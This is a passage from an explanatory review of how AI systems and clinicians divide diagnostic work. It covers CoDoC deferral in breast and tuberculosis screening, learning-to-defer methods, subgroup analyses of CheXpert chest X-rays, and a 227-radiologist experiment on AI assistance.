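Deferral changes the outcome only if the clinician disagrees with the AI. If the score is above the AI's cut-off, the AI would call the woman back for more tests. Sending her case to a clinician matters only if the clinician would clear her, which avoids a false alarm if she is healthy and misses a cancer if she isn't. For a score *z* above the cut-off, the advantage of deferring is therefore

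(1 − λ) × (share of healthy women who score *z* and whom the clinician clears) − λ × (share of women with cancer who score *z* and whom the clinician clears)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. Below the cut-off, the calculation compares the extra cancers a clinician would find with the extra false alarms. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive.

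Suppose the hospital's past data cover 10,000 women, 160 of them with cancer. In a narrow band of scores just above the cut-off, the clinicians cleared 150 women, of whom 147 were healthy and three had cancer. If λ is 0.5, one missed cancer among the 160 counts as much as 61.5 false alarms among the 9,840 healthy women. Deferring to the clinicians in this band would avoid 147 false alarms but miss three cancers, which count as about 185 false alarms, so the AI continues to read these cases. If only two of the women had had cancer, the clinicians would read them instead, so a single diagnosis can change who reads a whole group of future cases.

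To reduce this problem, CoDoC smooths the data, so that each band of scores also uses data from neighbouring bands. An earlier method searched the raw data for the best two score thresholds and deferred to clinicians when a score fell between them. With few cancers in the data, many different thresholds fit equally well, and the method has no basis for choosing among them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically when there were plenty of past cases and that CoDoC did better on the smallest set.

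### Breast screening in England and the United States

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, the second can see the first one's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues used the recorded decisions to calculate what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen which mammograms went to these readers. They tried some settings that favoured finding cancers and others that favoured avoiding false alarms.

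| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

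The best-known result compares CoDoC, which defers to double reading in some cases, with double reading for everyone. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives with the same number of cancers found, and 66% less work for clinicians, who would have made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The reduction in false positives may be somewhat smaller, because the specificities in the table imply about 20% and the reported recall rate fell from 48 to 41 women per 1,000. That would still be a large gain alongside the reduced workload.

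Some of the other comparisons are less favourable than they sound. The researchers treated two results as equivalent if one was no more than five percentage points worse, which is a wide margin for screening. When set to favour finding cancers, CoDoC with double reading would have found about 14 more than double reading alone. Specificity, which the researchers call non-inferior, would have fallen by one point, adding about 250 false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. The researchers also write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's time. At that setting, it would have found 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, or about 13 fewer.

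Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether CoDoC's rule for choosing which cases a human should review works for doctors whose decisions were not used to set it up. They checked this separately for each new reader in the English test data. CoDoC improved the sensitivity or the specificity of every reader, with average gains of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points respectively. These readers all worked in the same national programme, so the result is weak evidence about readers trained elsewhere.

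Among women over 70, the AI raised significantly more false alarms than the readers did. CoDoC sent more of these women to the readers, although it never received their ages, and recovered much of the lost specificity. It still didn't do better than the readers alone, so a rule that sent all women over 70 to a reader might have worked as well for them.

In the United States, the researchers tested the same AI on a screening population it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. After they refitted CoDoC on local cases, it found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than a single radiologist, or about 12 more among 174, and more than halved the number of readings. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.4 to 13.2 points. Because the deferral rule was fitted to local cases, the result shows that the method can adapt to another hospital, but not that a rule learned at one hospital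 works at another.

A second American test used a different developer's AI. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by more than three points.

### Five tuberculosis products on the same X-rays

The tuberculosis evaluation used data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who had both a chest X-ray and Xpert, a genetic test for tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. Xpert is expensive, so clinics can use the X-ray to decide who needs it. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products read the X-rays independently, and the Xpert result served as the reference standard. The researchers used half of the people to set up CoDoC and the other half to test it.

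All five products were significantly better than the radiologists, who had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. Deferring to the radiologists still raised the specificity of products 1, 2 and 3 by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, with almost no change in sensitivity. Products 2 and 3 were almost equally accurate alone, but product 3 gained about three times as much specificity as product 2. A hospital therefore can't tell from a product's accuracy how much deferring to radiologists could improve it.

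The gains also required radiologists to read many X-rays. With product 3, a radiologist read one in every 3.8 X-rays, or about 263 per 1,000 people. A five-percentage-point rise in specificity avoids at most 50 unnecessary Xpert tests per 1,000 people, so each avoided test required at least five readings. With product 2, each required at least 16. Whether this saves money depends on the local cost of a radiologist's time and of the test.

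Products 4 and 5, the two most accurate, did not benefit from CoDoC. It raised their specificity by nearly three points but lowered their sensitivity by one point or more, and a clinic can make a similar trade by raising the AI's cut-off. To check whether a better deferral rule would have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use the test answers to choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. It still did hardly better than the AI alone, so no rule based only on these products' scores could have added much.

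The radiologists probably still read some X-rays correctly that products 4 and 5 got wrong, since even chance would produce such cases. But the scores didn't separate these X-rays from those on which the radiologists were wrong. Because the patients and radiologists were the same for all five products, the difference must come from the AI. A hospital that changes its product or installs a more accurate version should therefore repeat the analysis before assuming that its old deferral rule still helps.

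### What the confidence score leaves out

CoDoC relies on how often clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score, but it can't predict whether a clinician will be right on a particular image. Suppose that 100 X-rays have the same score. On 50 of them, the radiologists err 2% of the time and the AI 20%, perhaps because old scars make it less accurate. On the other 50, the radiologists err 30% of the time and the AI 10%. Over all 100, the radiologists err on 16% and the AI on 15%, so CoDoC leaves them all to the AI. A rule that could distinguish the two groups would send the first 50 to the radiologists and leave the rest to the AI, which would cut the error rate to 6%. Predictors that use the image itself, like those in the retinal study, could in principle do this, but they need access to the images and many more doctors' readings.

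The results also come from simulations on previously collected data. Like the retinal study, the simulations assume that readers who saw only the selected cases would make the same decisions about them as they did when they read every case. Readers might also want to know the AI's score, which could influence them. Prospective studies of breast screening, in which the AI's score affects how many people read a mammogram, can test part of this assumption.

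When the AI does not defer an X-ray to a radiologist, the clinic also misses anything else the radiologist would have noticed. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may see a different lung disease, but the products in Dhaka were designed to look for tuberculosis.

### Predicting disagreement instead of error

Hospitals often don't know the correct answer for past cases, but they do have the AI's findings and the radiologist's report, which they can use to predict when the two will disagree. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (*Cell Reports Medicine*, 2023) did this for DrAid, a program that marks 21 kinds of findings on chest X-rays. The study used the records of 10,569 patients at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam and included only X-rays read by the ten radiologists with the most experience with the program.

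On average, the AI and the final report disagreed 6.5% of the time. The researchers designed a system that decides how to present the AI's findings based on the predicted disagreement, the urgency of the finding and the likely quality of the AI's answer. They estimated that it would reduce the radiologists' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of the disagreements on urgent findings received a second reading. They concluded that the hospital could balance safety and workload if the system made fewer false predictions of disagreement.

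The 6.5% combines cases where only the doctor was wrong with cases where only the AI was wrong, since exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree about whether a finding is present. The doctors might have been right in nearly all of these disagreements or in very few. The figure excludes errors that both made. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings while they wrote their reports, so they may have agreed with it more often than they would have independently.

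Studies that checked who was right have found very different answers:

- In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that when a reader and the AI disagreed about a mammogram, consultants were right 45% of the time, senior residents 37% and junior residents 33%.
- *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at children with brittle bones. When at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, the radiologists were right in 76 of 86 cases.
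- In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans. A chest radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report in all but two.

These studies determine the correct answer in different ways, and a majority of seven radiologists is harder to beat than a single junior reader, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the studies show that no single rule, such as "trust the doctor", works for all disagreements. CoDoC also depends on the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree, but it uses the biopsy or laboratory result to count how often each was right.

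### Doctors the system hasn't met

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) points out that much of the research on learning to defer assumes the doctor who receives cases is the one whose answers trained the system. Hospital staff, however, change often. Most methods also need every doctor to label every training image, which would be impractical for most hospitals.

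Nguyen and colleagues developed a method that fills in the missing labels. It alternates between estimating what each doctor would have said about the images they didn't label and using these estimates to update the model of each doctor and the deferral rule. The researchers tested it on a collection of tissue images with two pathologists, who were right on 91% and 87% of images, and removed 70% of each pathologist's labels. They scored the systems by their average accuracy as the AI's share of the cases varied. The standard method's score fell from 89.5 to 87.1, while the new method's fell only to 88.4, so on this collection most of the labels made little difference to its score.

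Another of their datasets, microscope images of mouse bone labelled by eight annotators, shows how unreliable a doctor's measured advantage can be. The standard method scored 79.6 with all the labels and 81.3 with 70% of them removed. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the system favoured whichever annotator did best on the training images, but the annotators' performance changed on the test images. All eight were right on roughly 80% to 85% of images, so the one who seemed best may have been lucky.

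Sending cases to the best doctor also gives that doctor more of the work. When a third pathologist, who was right on 99% of the images, joined the first two, the system sent that pathologist 46% of all cases. Dividing the human readings about equally among the pathologists lowered the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. This loss may be acceptable, because a tired doctor may not stay 99% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 readings, when the average was 50.

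*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) tries to help new doctors without training a new system for each one. It sorts past annotators into groups that make similar mistakes and trains one model for each group. A new doctor labels a small set of images with known answers (80 for the tissue images) and gets the model for the most similar group. The model then combines its reading with the doctor's answer. For two pathologists on the tissue images, average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 98.8%. For a third, who was already right on 99.6% of images, it fell to 99.3%. *L2CU* therefore compares each doctor with the AI first and doesn't pair them if the doctor is better.

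These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see. The researchers simulated the pathologists' answers on the test images, based on how often each pathologist confused one diagnosis with another. In the simulation, a pathologist is as likely to misread an easy image as a hard one with the same diagnosis. The retinal studies found that real doctors tend to misread the same difficult images as each other, and sometimes the same ones as the AI, which then can't correct their errors.

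*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, presented at a 2026 conference, uses a small sample of a new doctor's past answers to estimate how accurate that doctor is on each diagnosis. The estimate allows for uncertainty, so being right on two out of two melanomas counts for less than being right on 50 out of 50. In tests on medical images and on ordinary pictures with real human labels, the method improved deferral to new doctors with fewer labels than earlier methods. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the doctors in the medical tests were simulated. The gain was largest when the new doctors' strengths differed from those of the doctors in the training data. In that case, the accuracy score rose from 0.74 to 0.80 on blood-cell images and from 0.73 to 0.77 on skin lesions. When each doctor was about equally good at every diagnosis, the methods performed similarly. The method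 can estimate how well a doctor diagnoses melanoma overall, but it can't predict which melanomas that doctor will miss.

A system could also keep learning after a hospital has installed it. Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, proved that such a system can approach the best possible choices even as the available doctors change. In their general guarantee, the limit on the average excess error falls with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The system also needs to find out whether each decision was right. In tuberculosis screening, an Xpert test can show this quickly, but in the English breast-screening data the follow-up lasted 39 months, and by then both the readers and the AI may have changed.

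## Chest X-rays that every algorithm calls positive

CoDoC sorts patients by one AI's score and checks how often clinicians were right at each score. But a hospital may have several algorithms for the same task, and two patients with the same score from one may get different scores from another. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) asked whether doctors can add information that no algorithm in a collection provides. They looked for groups of patients whom none of the algorithms could tell apart, then checked whether doctors could pick out the ill patients within each group.

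### Groups that no algorithm can divide

The definition of such a group uses covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. If an algorithm gives only yes-or-no answers, the covariance between its answers and the disease is

(share of patients flagged and ill) − (share flagged) × (share ill)

The product of the share flagged and the share ill is the overlap expected by chance. For example, if 40 of 100 patients are ill and an algorithm flags 50 at random, about 20 of those 50 will be ill. If 30 of the 50 are ill, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the algorithm flags all 100 patients, the covariance is 0.40 − 1 × 0.40 = 0, because giving every patient the same answer doesn't separate the ill from the healthy.

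Alur and colleagues call a group of patients α-indistinguishable if, for every algorithm in the collection, the covariance between its predictions and the true outcome within the group lies between −α and α, where α is a small number. They assign every patient to exactly one such group. The groups can differ greatly in risk, with perhaps 5% of patients ill in one and 70% in another. The algorithms can identify a patient's group, but they are nearly useless for telling patients apart within it. If the collection contains only one algorithm, each group consists of patients who get the same score from it, much like CoDoC's bands of scores.

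The next step is to convert a doctor's answers into probabilities, separately for each group. For yes-or-no answers, the researchers take past cases from the group and calculate the share of ill patients among those the doctor called positive, and the share among those the doctor called negative. Their first theorem guarantees that in every group

squared error of these probabilities + 4 × (covariance of the doctor's answers with the outcome)² ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the collection + 2α

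The squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease.

Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill and each algorithm gives all 100 the same prediction, so α is 0. The best prediction the algorithms can make is 50% for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. A doctor calls 60 of the patients positive, and 40 of these are ill. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10, so by the theorem, using the doctor's answers can lower the squared error by at least 0.04. Patients the doctor calls positive have a 67% chance of disease, and the others have a 25% chance. Using these probabilities as the predictions gives a squared error of 0.208.

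The proof first shows that in an α-indistinguishable group, no algorithm can beat the group's average by more than 2α. It then shows that using the doctor's answers lowers the error of that average by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the answers. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most a quarter, which explains the factor of 4.

The theorem only requires the doctor's answers to vary with the disease, not to be accurate. It guarantees better probabilities, but these may not change any decisions. If a doctor's answer moves a patient's estimated risk from 70% to either 80% or 60%, a hospital that treats everyone above 50% will treat this patient either way. The guarantee also assumes the hospital knows the true shares and covariances, which it can only estimate from past cases.

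### The 148 patients

The researchers applied the method to CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released the collection for a competition and kept 500 further cases as a test set. Eight radiologists read the test cases. The majority vote of five was the reference standard, and the other three were the benchmark. According to *CheXphotogenic* (2020), the eight algorithms were the best available of the 94 on the competition's leaderboard in November 2019.

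The main analysis scored the algorithms and the radiologists on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the covariance rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the same answer. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) had reported average MCCs of 0.587 for the algorithms and 0.548 for the radiologists, a difference that chance could easily explain.

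Alur, Raghavan and Shah described each X-ray by the eight algorithms' yes-or-no answers, then used a standard clustering method to divide the patients into two groups. One contains the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight algorithms called positive. The other contains the 352 patients with any other combination of answers, so the algorithms may still be able to tell some of them apart.

The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not.

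| Who reads the X-ray | Patients without atelectasis cleared (of 42) | Patients with atelectasis found (of 106) | Correct answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 106 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 (42.9%) | 89 (84.0%) | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 (47.6%) | 77 (72.6%) | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 (19.0%) | 99 (93.4%) | 107 |

The radiologists did better than chance at identifying patients without atelectasis. Radiologist 1 cleared 35 of the 148 patients, and 18 of those 35 did not have it, against about ten expected by chance. Radiologist 2 correctly cleared 20 patients, against about 14 expected by chance, and radiologist 3 correctly cleared eight, against about four. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they did this by reading the images and not by knowing the patients' histories.

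A hospital could also identify these 148 patients before knowing who was ill, because it needs only the algorithms' answers. One algorithm's confidence might not be enough, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). An algorithm that gave each of the 148 patients a 72% chance of atelectasis would be perfectly calibrated for this group, but its score would not show which 42 were false alarms.

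### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform all eight algorithms on nearly 30% of patients. This is true if performance is measured by the MCC. But the algorithms gave all 148 patients the same answer, so their MCC in this group is zero by definition, and any radiologist whose answers were even slightly informative would score higher.

The radiologists' advantage disappears if performance means the number of errors. Radiologists 1 and 3 were each right about one more patient than the algorithms, and radiologist 2 was right about nine fewer. On average, the radiologists were wrong about 30.0% of the group and the algorithms about 28.4%, so the average difference in error per case slightly favours the algorithms.

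The 29.6% is therefore the size of a subgroup, not the share of cases where a doctor is more likely to be right. The doctors do better on an X-ray in this group only if the patient did not have atelectasis and at least one of the three radiologists said so. The published rates imply between 20 and 42 such X-rays, or 4% to 8.4% of the 500.

Whether radiologists should read this group depends on how bad each kind of error is. Radiologist 1 avoided 18 false alarms and missed 17 cases of atelectasis. All three radiologists do worse than the algorithms if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, but better if a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case, perhaps because it leads to an unnecessary CT scan. Under the basic rule for triage, a hospital with the first view would leave these 148 X-rays to the algorithms, and a hospital with the second would send them to the radiologists.

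The reference standard is a vote among five radiologists reading the same X-ray, not a CT scan, so some of the 42 apparent false alarms may be real cases that most of the radiologists missed.

### Where the algorithms draw the line

The analysis used only the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, so it would treat two of the 148 patients as identical even if the same algorithm scored one at 0.51 and the other at 0.99, both above its cut-off. The radiologists may therefore be adding information that the algorithms' scores already contain.

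The cut-offs also determine the size of the group. All eight algorithms must call a patient positive, so the group can't be larger than the number of patients flagged by the strictest one. Raising that algorithm's cut-off would shrink the group, even if the algorithms' scores and the radiologists' answers stayed the same. Rajpurkar and colleagues do not say how the cut-offs were chosen.

A fairer test would let each algorithm clear as many of the 148 patients as a radiologist did, starting with the lowest scores. If 18 of an algorithm's 35 lowest-scoring patients did not have atelectasis, it would match radiologist 1, and the hospital could get the same benefit by raising the algorithm's threshold for a positive result. If only ten did not have it, the radiologist would be adding information missing from the algorithm's score.

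Studies have made similar comparisons on all 500 test cases. Irvin and colleagues compared their model with the three radiologists across all possible cut-offs. The model was better than all three on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but worse than all three on atelectasis. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) reports that a later competition entry did better, beating an average of 2.6 of the three radiologists over the five conditions. That is 13 of 15 comparisons, so it must have beaten at least one radiologist on atelectasis. These results don't settle the question for the 148 patients, because a radiologist can do worse than an algorithm on the full set and better on a part of it.

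### Four other conditions and another hospital

The same eight algorithms and three radiologists were also tested on four other conditions. The table gives the average MCCs from Rajpurkar and colleagues, and Alur and colleagues' results from dividing the patients into two groups for each condition.

| Condition | Radiologists' MCC | Algorithms' MCC | 95% interval for algorithms minus radiologists | Within the groups |
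|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung) | 0.548 | 0.587 | −0.029 to 0.106 | All three radiologists beat every algorithm in one group |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.671 | 0.621 | −0.092 to −0.007 | At least two radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients |
| Consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces) | 0.359 | 0.336 | −0.104 to 0.076 | At least two radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients |
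| Edema (excess fluid in the lungs) | 0.507 | 0.550 | −0.033 to 0.114 | Similar pattern, but too little data to be confident |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.566 | 0.643 | 0.040 to 0.135 | Similar pattern, but too little data to be confident |

For pleural effusion, the radiologists were significantly better than the algorithms on average, so their advantage was not confined to a subgroup. For cardiomegaly, the algorithms were significantly better overall, and the data can't show whether radiologists add anything in some subgroup. Atelectasis and consolidation are the only clear cases in which radiologists and algorithms performed about equally on average but differed within a subgroup.

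The radiologists' advantage also depended on where the X-rays came from. Rajpurkar and colleagues ran the algorithms, without further training, on 420 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and compared them with a different set of radiologists. The algorithms had the higher average MCC on all five conditions, including pleural effusion, where radiologists had led on the Stanford X-rays. The researchers also gave the algorithms smartphone photographs of the Stanford X-rays. The radiologists, who had read the originals, then led by 0.099 on pleural effusion, twice their lead when the algorithms had the originals too. Alur and colleagues looked for groups only in the Stanford test set, so it is unknown whether radiologists at another hospital would help with X-rays that all eight algorithms call positive.

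### What newer algorithms would change

The eight algorithms date from 2019 and were trained on the same dataset, so they may share mistakes. One possible cause is the training labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports. For atelectasis, the program marked 15.7% of cases as uncertain, about as many as it marked positive. Irvin and colleagues found that treating uncertain cases as positive gave the highest AUC for atelectasis on a validation set of 200 cases, 0.858 compared with 0.811 when they treated them as negative. Competitors who did the same would have trained their algorithms to flag doubtful X-rays, which might explain some of the 42 shared false alarms. An algorithm trained on better labels might avoid them.

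Adding a newer algorithm to the original eight would either shrink the group they all call positive or leave it unchanged. If the new algorithm correctly cleared 10 of the 42 patients without atelectasis and wrongly cleared 5 of the 106 with it, 133 patients would remain. The hospital would need to check whether radiologists still added information on those 133, because the new algorithm might have removed the cases radiologists found easy. If the hospital replaced the old algorithms instead, the group could become larger or smaller.

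Atelectasis was still difficult for later image-reading networks. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), a network had an AUC of 0.80 on atelectasis and 0.92 on pleural effusion. The AUC also depends on the reference standard. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) tested models on MIMIC-CXR, another public collection. One had an AUC of 0.74 on atelectasis against labels based on the images, but only 0.59 against labels taken from the findings section of the radiologists' reports. A comparison of old and new algorithms would therefore need the same reference standard for both.

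Human judgement can still add information when the collection of algorithms is much larger. Alur and colleagues tested this outside medicine by asking volunteers to guess from a photograph of a team whether it had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best group of volunteers was right 67.3% of the time and the algorithm 72.2%, yet the volunteers' guesses were informative in every non-empty group of photographs. This held against every possible decision tree up to five levels deep. But the trees used only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling, while the volunteers saw the whole picture. A network that took the photograph itself as input might have found the same information.

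### How the swap test works

The X-ray method extends a 2023 audit by Alur and colleagues. They paired emergency patients who matched on all nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, the standard risk score for bleeding in the gut, and swapped the doctors' decisions. No two X-rays are identical, so the later work compares patients for whom the algorithms give similar predictions.

The test makes 1,000 copies of the data and, in each, swaps each pair's decisions with a probability of one half. If the doctors have no extra information, the real data should resemble the copies. The p-value is the share of copies with fewer errors than the real data, with ties broken at random.

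A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. That was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs, and swapping added errors in 42 of them and removed errors in two. If the doctors had no extra information, the chance of such an uneven split would be less than one in a billion. The evidence is much weaker with a sample of 100 pairs, where five swaps added errors and one removed them, for a p-value of 0.061.

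Each swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed patient and one unnecessary admission or removes one of each. The result therefore holds however the two errors are weighted, whereas the radiologists' advantage on the 148 X-rays depends on the weighting. But the result shows only that the doctors have extra information, not that a hospital should follow their decisions.

The test can mislead if the paired patients aren't similar enough. In a simulation with 500 cases and an expert who had no private information, the test wrongly detected such information every time the researchers forced all the cases into pairs. This is not a serious problem for the bleeding patients, because all 1,000 pairs were identical on the nine facts. Pairing patients by their total score instead gave a similar result, with 36 swaps adding errors and three removing them.

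A bigger concern is how the study recorded bad outcomes. Urgent treatment to stop bleeding counted only if it happened in the hospital. If doctors admitted only one of two patients with the same bleed, that patient might be treated and count as a bad outcome, while the other recovered at home and counted as a good one. The doctors would then seem to have known which patient was at risk. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and because their data showed whether patients who went home later returned. The data included only returns to the same hospital system.

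### How a less accurate doctor can add information

The emergency doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. They admitted many patients unnecessarily because they were trying not to send home anyone in danger. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it would have missed 27% of the bad outcomes.

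The doctors' extra information might be, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the medical record may not either, but a doctor can ask the patient. The doctor might still make more errors than the score overall, by being too cautious or giving the nine facts the wrong weight.

Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the outcome depends on two facts and some random noise. The algorithm has one fact and uses it perfectly. The expert has both, but only notices whether each is above or below zero, and also makes random mistakes. The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, half the expert's 2.67, yet the swap test detected the expert's private information in 94% of the simulated datasets. Part of the expert's answer can be predicted from the fact they share, and the remainder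 reflects the hidden fact and the random mistakes. Adding a suitable fraction of this remainder to the algorithm's prediction would cut its squared error to about 1.21.

Using real doctors' information proved harder. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* used 2,893 of the bleeding patients to form seven groups that no decision tree of up to three levels could usefully divide. The doctors' decisions were informative within these groups, but on the other 724 patients, adding those decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

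The groups could still be used to divide the work between doctors and automatic rules. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One of these automated 86% of decisions and left doctors only the group in which their judgement added the most. It caught 97.4% of the bad outcomes, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and unnecessarily admitted 53.6% of the other patients, compared with 77.0%. For the 724 patients, that means about 98 fewer unnecessary admissions and about seven more patients wrongly sent home. Under clinical guidelines, such rules should catch at least 99% of bad outcomes, so the researchers caution that this policy may not be suitable for real use.

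A more cautious policy automated only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, and admitted all of them. The doctors had also admitted everyone in that group, so the policy made the same errors they did. The researchers compared the policies on the same 724 patients they used to report the results, so a hospital that chose the best-looking policy should expect somewhat worse results on new patients.

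## An experiment with 227 radiologists: who should read which chest X-ray

In the comparison on Stanford X-rays, doctors and algorithms worked separately, but hospitals usually show the AI's result to a radiologist, who then decides. A hospital could have each X-ray read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared all three options in an experiment with 227 radiologists and calculated which would be best for which X-rays.

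### The patients, the readers and the reference standard

The researchers used the past records of 324 patients from Stanford's health system. Of the 227 radiologists, 194 worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 for a hospital group in Vietnam. The 227 were about as accurate on these patients as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the X-rays.

The AI was the 2019 model by Irvin and colleagues, which estimates the probability of various conditions from the X-ray alone. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which here meant the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment therefore varied access to the history and to the AI's probabilities independently, so a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both.

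The experiment had three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- In the second, the 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients four times, once in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They had the history for half of the patients.

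The first design rules out memory effects, but unlike the other two, it can't show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes when the AI's result appears. In the second, radiologists might have remembered the AI's earlier result, but the researchers found no sign that a result shown in one session influenced the next. The third mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

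For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. Cardiomediastinal abnormality is a change in the heart or the central part of the chest.

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard. They read all 324 X-rays along with the patients' histories, and a condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%. No participant was marked against their own answer, which avoids one of the problems with the retinal data. The standard is still only an opinion, though, and for about 30% of the cases the specialists' answers were too scattered or too close to 50% to show clearly which way the group leaned.

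### The average results

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with that of a radiologist who had seen the patient's history reached 0.88, so the two together contain more information than the AI alone.

The AI's rank among the radiologists depended on the reference standard. On cases where the specialists clearly leaned one way, the AI beat 61% of the radiologists. When the researchers replaced the specialists with the average of the other participants, it beat only 43% to 48%. Its rank also varied by condition. It beat 89% of radiologists on atelectasis, 54% on pleural effusion and 42% on edema. The eight competition algorithms had also done better against radiologists on atelectasis than on pleural effusion, so that difference held with new radiologists, although all the patients again came from Stanford.

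Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between the probability a radiologist stated in each reading and the standard. If a radiologist gives a 30% chance of disease, the deviation is 0.30 if the patient doesn't have the disease and 0.70 if the patient does. With the X-ray alone, the average deviation was 0.226. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4.0%. Adding the AI's help raised it by 0.003, a change that chance could easily explain.

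When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Readings took about 4% longer with it.

The benefit of the clinical history is less certain than it seems, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same histories. When the researchers used the other participants as the standard, the history reduced the deviation by 0.014 if those participants had also seen it, but made no detectable difference if they had seen only the X-ray. The history could still be useful, since a persistent cough makes it more likely that an opacity is pus from pneumonia, and a panel that knows about the cough is probably closer to the truth. But the experiment can't show whether the history made radiologists more accurate or only brought them closer to people who had read the same notes.

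### Low scores and middling scores

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped on some X-rays and did harm on others. The effect varied with the AI's score, its stated probability of disease. Seeing a score below 0.2 improved the radiologists' readings, but seeing one between about 0.2 and 0.6 made them worse. Too few cases had scores above 0.8 to tell whether seeing them helped.

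Sorting by the radiologists' own opinions gave a matching result. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure without it, and made readings worse for those who had been nearly certain the patient was healthy.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists with the AI. On X-rays with scores below 0.2, the AI alone did better than the radiologists, even those who could see its score. In the uncertain range, the radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without its help. Part of their lead there arises because a score of 0.5 always deviates from the answer by 0.5, so any reader who leans toward the right answer more often than not will beat it. The researchers' later calculation of who should read which X-rays avoids this problem because it counts wrong decisions.

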